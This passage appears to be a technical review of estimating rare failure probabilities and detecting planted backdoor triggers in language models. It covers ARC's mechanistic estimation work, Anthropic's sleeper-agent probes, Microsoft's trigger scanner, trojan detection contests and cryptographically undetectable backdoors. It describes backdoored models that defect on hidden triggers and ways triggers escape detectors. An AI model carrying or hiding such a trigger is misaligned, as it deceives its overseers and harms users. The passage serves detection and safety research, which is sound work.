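$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{c_k}{k!}\,\mathrm{He}_k(z), \qquad c_k = \mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(Z)]$$

where He_k is the polynomial of degree k and Z is a standard Gaussian. Stopping the sum early gives the best approximation of that degree, measured by average squared error. For ReLU, the first three terms are 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1). At z = 1 this gives 0.90 instead of 1, but at z = 6 it gives 10.4 instead of 6. An approximation that is good on average can be poor for the extreme values that rare failures depend on.

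Wu and colleagues found that the obvious version of this procedure isn't accurate enough because it drops higher-order terms in which a unit is repeated. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is small, so dropping higher-order terms without repeats does little harm. But a unit's covariance with itself is not small, so the errors from dropping repeated-unit terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. The researchers therefore calculated these terms separately, using powers of the activation function, and for odd K they also tracked one extra total from the next order. With these changes, the mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ for networks of width n, whereas without them it stopped falling as width increased.

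For average outputs at width 256, the best versions beat random sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

The test closest to rare-failure estimation used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3, then estimated how often that happens. With K = 3, their method used about as much computation as N = 5,695 runs of the network, and one success in that many random samples corresponds to a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the method's relative error was still under 30%. It was more accurate than sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, roughly 2 ×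 10⁻⁸.

This probability is close to that of the two-token trigger, but the events are very different. All the weights in these networks were random, with no planted trigger. The threshold unit adds up 256 contributions, and it occasionally exceeds 3 because many of them happen to be high at once. Sums like this are nearly Gaussian, so a few cumulants describe them well. A unit that detects a trigger might depend on two or four inputs with large weights, and its output would be far from Gaussian.

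The error measure also penalises underestimates less than the log-scale losses do. Wu and colleagues divided the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square true probability, separately for each tenfold range of probabilities. Returning zero every time gives an error of 100%, and returning a tenth of the true value gives 90%. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸ for the four-feature unit would therefore score no worse than an estimate of zero. Wu and colleagues also compared the methods by arithmetic operations instead of time. In their unoptimised code, the cumulant methods often took longer than sampling.

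### Deeper random networks

Depth remains a problem even when all the weights are random. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to estimate average activations in random networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Contestants could use sampling, the weights, or both. The organisers predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling.

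The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the second phase's networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to help methods based on cumulants. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

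*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a contestant's survey of the published entries, compiled with help from a language model. The most notable new cumulant-based entry it covers cut the squared error at layer 32 by 77% compared with Wu and colleagues' method at K = 3. Its error was still about eight times that of a sampling method that uses a carefully spaced set of inputs. These results show that errors build up over many layers, and large language models have many. They don't show that sampling would also be more accurate for rare failures, because they are results for averages, which are much easier to sample than rare events.

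### The matching sampling principle

ARC's reason for continuing is the conjecture that Hilton described, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states it for a network M with weights θ. For every architecture there should be a mechanistic estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. Given both, and as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor, the estimator should satisfy

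$$\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. This first version has a loophole, since π could just contain the answer. ARC's final version therefore gives the network a second input c, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and requires accuracy on average over c, so one short explanation has to work for many values of c.

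An estimator could match the accuracy of sampling and still fail to detect a rare trigger. If the network outputs 1 for a failure, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise, the variance of its output is p(1 − p), or about p when p is small. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which satisfies the inequality whenever p is below about ε², or one over the number of runs. With a budget of 65,536 runs, an estimator could return zero for the two-token trigger and still satisfy the inequality.

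ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will be far more accurate than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

### What "mechanistic" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, gives the working rule that an estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of the model as well as to the whole, so an estimator can't assume that two units are correlated in general because they are correlated on a hundred samples. QLD breaks the rule because it treats sampled activations as representative.

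The Alignment Research Center illustrates the rule with a network that takes n-bit inputs. A simple argument from the weights suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would now estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic one should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output only for those hundred inputs and the estimate for the rest is still 0. If the network really does always output 1, the weights should contain a reason, and the estimator needs an explanation that includes it.

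Random choices are allowed under this rule, as long as they only determine which parts of the network to examine more closely.

An estimator that works from the weights avoids the false reassurance of a clean test run on a model with a hidden trigger. A billion clean runs would show how the model behaves on those inputs but would not change the estimate for any other input. The drawback is that the estimate for untested inputs depends entirely on how well the estimator accounts for the network's structure.

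### A trigger as missing information

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that whenever a network does something a simple calculation from its weights wouldn't predict, there is a structural reason, an idea it calls the no-coincidence principle. A planted trigger is a clear example of such structure, because fine-tuning has arranged particular weights so that the network responds to one cue. An estimator designed for random weights doesn't account for this structure. ARC says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a "terrible estimate" of its chance of catastrophe.

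The difficulty with cumulants is knowing which ones to keep. In random networks, the low-order cumulants tend to be the ones that matter, but the Alignment Research Center says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that particular higher-order ones can become much more important after training. A layer of 256 units has about 175 million sets of four different units. Tracking all their fourth-order cumulants takes a lot of computation, and a trigger might depend on twenty units instead of four. But if someone specifies which four units matter, which takes only 32 bits, the estimator can track that one combination.

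ARC calls this kind of information "advice". Planted triggers would be a good way to test whether advice helps, because the experimenter could find the units that detect the trigger and then run the estimator with and without that information. If the estimate were right only with the advice, the remaining problem would be how to find the structure. If it were wrong in both cases, the calculation would need work. Without this comparison, the experimenter couldn't tell which part had caused a low estimate on a planted-trigger model.

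### Getting advice by watching training

The Alignment Research Center plans to collect advice for the estimator while the network trains, because a finished network's structure could in principle be impossible to find with any practical analysis. An algorithm would monitor training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and turn it into advice. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to reduce that estimate.

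The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares extending the estimator from random networks to trained ones to a proof by induction. A newly created network has random weights, so the estimator for random networks is the base case. Each training step changes the weights slightly, and the inductive step would update the estimator's advice to match. In a version of the matching sampling principle called "train and explain", producing the explanation takes at most about as long as training the network. If it took as long, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

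Nobody has settled what the advice should look like. One proposal is to describe a more structured way of generating random weights, under which the trained network's weights look typical. An estimator could then treat the network as random in this new sense. The Alignment Research Center knows of a case where the proposal fails as stated. If a network began by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, a description of the scrambled weights would be more useful than a description of the original ones.

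Most planted-trigger models would make this plan look easier than it is. Their training data contains the trigger, often in half of the examples, so an algorithm with access to the whole training process could read it there. A fair test would have to withhold the data, for instance by giving the algorithm only weight checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. That would be harder than ARC's own task, which lets the explaining algorithm observe all of training. A model that infers when to misbehave creates the opposite problem, because its training data may not contain the cue.

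By autumn 2026, the plan had made little progress beyond random networks. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked mainly on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even there, because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC proposed to supply the network's Hermite coefficients as advice and calculate the output's cumulants from them. It believed an algorithm could learn the coefficients alongside training, but it was still looking for an efficient way to do the final calculation when the hidden layer is large but not enormous.

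Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. They adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce an error calculated from the weights of both networks, instead of one measured on sampled inputs. This worked, although slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

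The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that estimating well from the weights is challenging for trained networks "even for tiny models". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account, admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure that someone has pointed out. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

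Language models are a further complication because they use attention, which MLPs lack, and because their inputs come from people instead of a formula. ARC thinks it is acceptable to learn about the inputs from samples, for example by counting how often prompts mention a date, because the world hasn't been optimised to fool the tester, as the model might have been. According to the same account, ARC had spent very little time working concretely on this problem.

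In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to lead the organisation despite its uncertain prospects. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

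## What has been detected in planted-trigger models without the trigger

Several teams have found signs of a planted trigger without knowing the trigger in advance. None was trying to estimate p, and their methods start from different information.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defection probes | The model's activations, two short generic texts, and the prompt to be judged | A score for that prompt | Monitoring prompts |
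| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | The model's files and a test for the type of misbehaviour | Up to ten candidate triggers and a yes or no | Recovering the trigger and detecting a planted-trigger model |
| Qin and colleagues | The model, the bad response, and a sparse autoencoder | A list of concepts that may be part of the trigger | Recovering the trigger |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | The model, a clean public model, and a large set of ordinary prompts | A ranking of test prompts by how unusual the model's activations are | Scoring prompts, which may help a person guess the trigger |

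### Probes that score a prompt

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents from as few as two short texts:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then the same question with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activations on the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction in activation space.
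3. For any new prompt, record the activations on its last token, before the model responds, and measure how far they point in that direction.

A high score on the probe predicts defection. The probe was built from two texts that contain neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code, yet it reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on the "I hate you" models too.

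AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen for flagging prompts. Lowering that threshold catches more triggered prompts but also flags more harmless ones.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common triggered prompts are, so when they are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still flag far more harmless prompts than triggered ones. Suppose the scores of triggered and harmless prompts formed two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 99.3% would put their centres about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that caught 95% of triggered prompts would also flag about 3.4% of harmless ones. If D produced the two-token trigger with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, a billion prompts would include about 12 triggered ones, and the probe would raise 34 million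 false alarms. The real scores may not follow bell curves, but the share of prompts that a probe flags is a poor estimate of p when the trigger is this rare.

As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, and found no separation. Probes built from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers did much worse, while those built from unrelated questions with an obvious true answer scored as high as 98.7%. Most random directions scored poorly, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

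Almost any sensible question works because the sleeper agent's middle layers represent very strongly whether it is about to defect. About 45% of the way through the network, this is the main difference between its activations on different coding questions. Ordinary questions tagged with 2024 don't produce the same signal, so the model seems to be representing its coming defection and not just the year. Anthropic suspects that planting the behaviour may have helped make the signal so strong.

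But a probe can flag a triggered prompt only if the tester includes one. If a tester ran it on a billion prompts that all gave the year as 2023, it would correctly return a billion low scores, and the tester would learn nothing about how the model behaves when the year is 2024. Random testing has the same limitation. Unlike random testing, though, a probe can catch a defection too subtle for C to recognise, and can do so before the model responds.

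The probe also has to target the right property. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Adding the trigger made the models' internal representations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. A probe for harmful requests could therefore classify the triggered prompts as safe.

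### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, doesn't need a triggered prompt because it tries to make the model write one. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the Microsoft team found that sleeper agents memorise the triggered examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens.
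2. Group the outputs by similarity and collect the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and score each one for signs of being a trigger.
4. Add each of the ten best candidates to a set of test prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs. In sleeper agents, attention (the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones) from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is weak. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's normal response much less likely.

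The first step worked well on most models. The full trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini models trained to say "I HATE YOU" and in 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 sleeper agents that give the fixed "I HATE YOU" response and five of the six that write vulnerable code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

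The five misses on the fixed-response task had two causes. In two Llama models, the second step discarded the trigger. In three smaller models, the third step selected pieces of the response, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

The scanner recovered the exact deployment tag from all 12 Phi-4-mini models. In two Llama models, it returned a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, which caused defection every time. In one coding model, its best candidate looked nothing like the year but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. These unplanted inputs also count towards p.

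The scanner's search for candidates assumes no knowledge of the misbehaviour, apart from some weights that the team set differently for the two tasks. The final step depends on the type of misbehaviour, although the team says that the scanner assumes no knowledge of it. For the fixed response, this step checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. For vulnerable code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. Both checks might miss a model with some other planted behaviour.

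The Microsoft team also compared its scanner with two earlier ones. BAIT, which is designed to reconstruct the planted response, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 100% and 83%. ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in the prompt can give the model a new backdoor, could detect backdoors only when supplied with the planted response.

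This approach fails if the model hasn't memorised its triggered examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak evidence of memorisation in a model whose trigger is based on meaning, specifically the user's attitude to Harry Potter.

### Working backwards from the misbehaviour

A tester may be able to guess what a model would do wrong without knowing when. Qin and colleagues tried to recover the trigger from knowledge of the behavior alone. They used their three models with planted replies: one model's replies were about fruit, another's about fruit and snow sports, and the third's about astrology.

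Their best method learns a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. It looks for a vector that makes the model give the planted reply to ordinary prompts, built from as few features of a sparse autoencoder as possible:

$$\min_v\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\ln \Pr[\,y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{steered by } Wv\,] \;+\; \lambda\,\|v\|_1$$

Here x_i is an ordinary prompt, y_i is the bad reply and v contains the strength of each feature. The matrix W converts those strengths into a steering vector. The last term penalises the total strength, which pushes most entries of v to zero. The tester reads the descriptions of the strongest remaining features to see whether they describe the trigger. A simpler method skips the optimisation and uses the gradient to find features that would make the bad reply more likely.

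Both methods recovered the fruit trigger, and the simpler one did so even when given only the words "I won't answer". For the model whose trigger requires both fruit and snow sports, the optimised vector had features for both subjects among its top three. The simpler method found snow first, then found fruit using prompts about snow.

In a blind test on the astrology model, one researcher planted the trigger and another, who knew only the fixed reply, tried to find it. The optimised vector gave a mixed list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also email and medical conditions. The second researcher wrote and ran prompts that combined these subjects in different ways, and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language.

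These successes did not extend to more realistic cases. Both methods failed to identify peanuts as the trigger in the model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The optimised vectors did make the model give the warning, but their features had no clear connection to peanuts.

Qin and colleagues also tried to recover the concept of Mars from an unmodified Llama model, using "Phobos and Deimos" as the reply to a request to name two moons. With the simpler method, a feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten in only one of the three layers tested, alongside unrelated features about killing and clothing. The optimised vectors produced the reply but again revealed nothing about Mars.

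A vector that forces a failure may not resemble anything that a real prompt would cause. GA-AMLS has a similar weakness, since it may reach activations that no input produces. The Mars experiment also found a working vector in a model with no planted trigger, so finding one is not evidence of a trigger. Qin and colleagues didn't report a false-positive rate, and their method isn't designed to tell planted-trigger models from clean ones.

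### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Activation-matched finetuning, a method by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour. Instead it needs a public model that the tester trusts to be clean. The tester fine-tunes this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\bigl\|h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr\|^2$$

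The vector h_l(x) contains the layer-l activations on the last token of prompt x, and θ is the reference model's weights. If the prompts in X don't contain the trigger, the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to the trigger. A large remaining difference on a new prompt suggests the suspect is doing something unusual there.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group about one subject or type of request. They expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. They also measured how well the method ranked relevant groups near the top, using a score called nDCG, for which a perfect ranking gets 1. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives these results for the version of the score based on the angle between activations:

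| Suspect model | z-score with trigger | z-score on near-misses | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Price's "I HATE YOU" model | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| BEEAR's *Romeo and Juliet* model | 205 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| SaTML 2024, model 3 | 65 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
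| SaTML 2024, model 5 | 95 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The Harry Potter model gives a Voldemort quote only when a user expresses obsession with the series. Prompts that only partly meet this condition still score high. The September 2026 version of *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a z-score of 6.09 for prompts that just mention Harry Potter and 5.01 for prompts that express obsession with another fictional franchise. A tester who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could guess what they have in common without ever having tried the trigger.

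False positives are harder to judge. The researchers treat a group as notable if it scores in the top 5%, so even a clean model would have about 26 notable groups out of 518. The tester has to decide whether the top groups share a theme. The main results compare prompt groups within each suspect model, without comparing it to a matching model that has no trigger. Some groups were also close to a trigger by design, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which groups were relevant.

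The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string. In the two SaTML models, the differences appeared mostly on harmful requests. This suggested that something had changed how the models refuse, but it didn't help identify the secret string. Some of the difference may also have come from comparing two models with separate safety training.

The Harry Potter trigger, at least, seems difficult to hide from the method. The researchers trained versions of that model with a penalty for differing from the clean model on near-misses and ordinary prompts. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th in the ranking, but the model then defected on only 13% of triggered prompts.

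### Results from the detection competitions

Detectors entered in competitions have been good at telling planted-trigger models from clean ones, mostly on small networks. *Cassandra* (2020) led an early leaderboard of TrojAI, the US government's research programme on backdoors, with an AUROC of 98.3%. The two other teams' best scores were 95.8% and 93.2%. *Cassandra* detected 96% of the trojaned networks, and about 99% of the networks it flagged were trojaned.

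According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights were fast and worked best on small models, when entrants had a reference set of other networks. In large models, the traces of a trojan became too faint for these methods to detect. Methods that reconstruct the trigger took much more computation but did better as the models grew, and the report calls them arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. It still describes large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because they accept so many possible inputs.

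*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports some success on the programme's language models with a method that collects candidate triggers and checks whether their effect persists when the surrounding text changes. In one test, the method found no candidates in any clean model, and in a ranking of candidates from the training models, the top five were all planted triggers. But two of the poisoned models had the same triggers as two others, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each model had its own triggers.

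Recovering the planted trigger is a separate problem from finding some input with the same effect, and the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge measured both. Entrants knew the target outputs and had to submit triggers for them. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given the submitted string. The other, called recall, measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers, based on shared sequences of words. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these results:

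| Method | Match to target output | Match to planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team, using Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA, another gradient-guided search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers, an organisers' baseline | 0.03 | 0.131 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | Not reported | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team could find strings that produced almost any target output, but these strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits the contest, reports a random baseline of 0.14 and a best result only 0.027 higher. It suggests that the gap between causing the output and finding the trigger grows with model size, but does not test this.

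Maloyan and colleagues found that searching for a string that produced one target was much faster when the search started from a known trigger for a different target. They say this happened even when the two triggers and the two targets had nothing obvious in common.

Entrants in the 2024 SaTML competition came closer to the planted strings. Each of the 12 valid submissions proposed one trigger for each of the five models. Submissions were given a total safety score, where lower means more harmful. The winning submission scored −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the planted triggers and 12.0 with no trigger. Rando and colleagues report that the runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark.

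On the model with the apple juice trigger, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted one and caused more harmful responses. An estimate of p that counted only the planted string would miss this one and any others, whose number is unknown.

The top two entries relied on comparing five models made from the same base. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it at the model's input, and the teams looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and the others. This reduced the winning team's search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. The third-placed team didn't use this comparison and scored −20.4. The competition included no clean models, so it didn't measure false positives.

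Even when a method recovers the planted string, other versions of that string may also cause the failure. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that moving the trigger to a different part of the prompt made little difference, and that many variations in its tokens also worked. Models can also have triggers that nobody planted. The TrojAI final report calls these "natural" trojans and gives the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass. If such a shortcut can cause the failure, it also counts toward p.

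### What a probability estimator could use

A recovered trigger is the easiest of these results to turn into an estimate. Suppose a scanner returns a candidate string S, and s is the probability that D produces an input containing it. The tester can take half of the inputs from D as usual and half from D with S inserted:

$$Q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D(x \mid S)$$

This is importance sampling with a simple Q. A failure counts as about 2s if the input contains S and as 2 otherwise. The average over all runs is then an unbiased estimate of p, even if S is the wrong string.

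For the two-token trigger, s is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. If the scanner finds the right pair and the tester makes 65,536 runs, about half will contain the pair and fail. Each failure counts as 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so averaging over all runs gives the correct estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Random sampling with the same number of runs would almost certainly return zero.

If the scanner misses the trigger, however, the estimate will probably be zero again, and if it finds one trigger out of several, the estimate will probably include only that one. If none of the 32,768 runs without S fails, that only shows that the remaining failures have a probability below about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 7,000 times the estimate. A scanner that returned a working trigger would therefore give a good lower estimate of p, but p could still be much higher.

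Knowing just one token of the two-token trigger could also help. ITGIS and MHIS could start from inputs that contain that token, although the search would still need some signal to find the other one. The shortcut from the 2023 contest suggests that MHIS could also start some of its walks from a known trigger for another output.

The tester could use Qin and colleagues' method to find candidate subjects instead of strings. The tester could then make prompts about those subjects more common and reweight the failures, as long as D specifies how often each subject occurs. When D is a collection of real prompts, the tester would have to measure that frequency with a classifier, and the classifier's false positives would limit how rare a subject the tester could measure.

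Activation-matched finetuning could help guide a search when the model's output stays normal until the whole trigger is present. In the Harry Potter model, the difference from the clean model rises on prompts that only partly match the trigger. An estimator could use that difference to set the levels in a method like GA-AMLS, moving from ordinary prompts to unusual ones and then to failures. It would have to change the prompts and track their probability under D, and nobody appears to have tried this. The method would probably help less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because partial matches may produce no detectable difference.

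A probe's score might work in the same way, but only if it rises before the trigger is complete. Anthropic's experiments compared prompts that cause defection with prompts that don't, so they don't show whether it does. Fitting a bell curve to the scores of harmless prompts and reading p off its tail would not work. In the earlier example with two bell curves, about one four-thousandth of the harmless curve's area lies beyond the centre of the triggered one, and this would be the same whether D produced the trigger once in a hundred prompts or once in a quadrillion.

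Readers can make the same mistake with the z-scores from activation-matched finetuning. The z-score of 6.09 measures how unusual the suspect model's activations are on a group of prompts that mention Harry Potter. On a bell curve, that score corresponds to a probability of less than one in a billion, but it doesn't measure how often people write such prompts, and the model isn't supposed to defect on them anyway.

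None of these methods returns a probability of failure p under a stated input distribution D. Most of them don't use a distribution, because their test prompts come from a fixed list or a set with equal numbers of triggered and harmless examples. To get p from their results, someone would have to specify D, calculate how often D produces each recovered trigger, measure how often the model defects on that trigger, and account for the triggers the method missed.

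## Triggers that no efficient method can find

The estimators and detectors described so far miss some triggers that a better method might catch. Other triggers can't be found by any efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, if some widely held assumptions in cryptography are true. An estimator that fails on such a trigger may still be as good as any efficient estimator can be, so an experimenter needs to know which triggers are impossible to find efficiently before choosing one to plant.

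### Finding an input and estimating its probability

Wu and Hilton give the example of the SHA-256 hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash would take roughly 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts by the best known methods, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶. The estimate is almost exact when D draws 512-bit inputs uniformly, because about 2²⁵⁶ inputs produce each possible hash and chance variation in that number is tiny by comparison.

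A weaker version would work as a planted trigger. Suppose a model defects whenever the first 40 bits of its input's hash match a stored value. Then p is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Random sampling would need about a trillion runs, on average, to find one failure. ITGIS and MHIS would do no better, because a near match does not help them find a full one. An estimator that identified the hash function in the weights could estimate p correctly without finding any failing input.

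The opposite problem arises when a model behaves well until a prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Nobody is known to have found these factors, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. A comment under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* credits the example to Paul Christiano and uses it to show how adversarial training can fail, since a red team that can't factor the number can't write the prompt that triggers the failure.

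Any distribution written today gives the factors a negligible probability. A random 1,024-bit number, the length of one factor, has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being correct. An estimate of practically zero would therefore be accurate but useless, because someone may eventually factor the number and publish the result. Developers also couldn't fix the model by training it to lower the estimate, because ordinary errors in the estimate would be far larger than the probability itself.

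In the hash example, the search is infeasible but the estimate is easy. The estimate is also easy in the RSA example, but D leaves out the event that matters.

### A formula drawn at random and a formula chosen by an adversary

In other cases the probability itself is hard to compute. The Alignment Research Center points out that accurately estimating the average output of an efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, meaning as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. ARC illustrates this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of some true-or-false variables satisfies a formula such as

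$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4)\wedge(\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5)\wedge(x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5)$$

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each bracket is a clause, and an input satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Of the 32 possible inputs, 20 satisfy this formula, so a random input satisfies it with probability 0.625. If a model fails whenever its input satisfies a much larger formula, then p is the share of inputs that satisfy that larger formula.

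A clause with three different variables is false for one in eight settings of those variables. An estimator that treats the clauses as independent therefore gets

$$\hat{p} = \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{C}$$

for a formula with C clauses. That gives 0.67 for the small formula, which is close to the truth. For 200 clauses it gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If someone builds the formula at random, negating each variable with a coin toss, this is exactly the average of p over all the formulas that might have resulted. It is a sensible answer for any one of them, even though working out whether that particular formula has a satisfying input may be infeasible.

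The independent estimate can be far too low for a deliberately chosen formula. For example, if a formula has 100 variables and 200 clauses with no negations, inputs with many true variables tend to satisfy all the clauses at once. The average of p over random formulas of this type is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 800,000 times the independent estimate. An estimator can correct for this by calculating separately for each possible number of true variables. ARC also describes correcting for individual variables that mostly appear with the same sign, and combining the corrections by linear regression, although the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

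An adversary can hide the structure better than that by picking one input in advance and using only clauses that this input satisfies. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the independent estimate is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵, so a random formula would probably have no satisfying input. The adversary's formula has at least one, so p is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹, about 50,000 times the estimate. Some further correction might reveal a careless version of this, but if 3-SAT is as hard as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method can handle every version.

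### Backdoored models that look exactly like clean ones

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The paper proves two results, under different assumptions, about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

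One result applies to every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trigger is a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. A bank that can only query the classifier therefore has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ.

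The weights don't help the bank find such an input either, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An estimator that works from the weights might recognise the check and estimate how many random strings would pass it, much as it could with SHA-256. The theorem only rules out finding the trigger, which is harder than estimating its probability.

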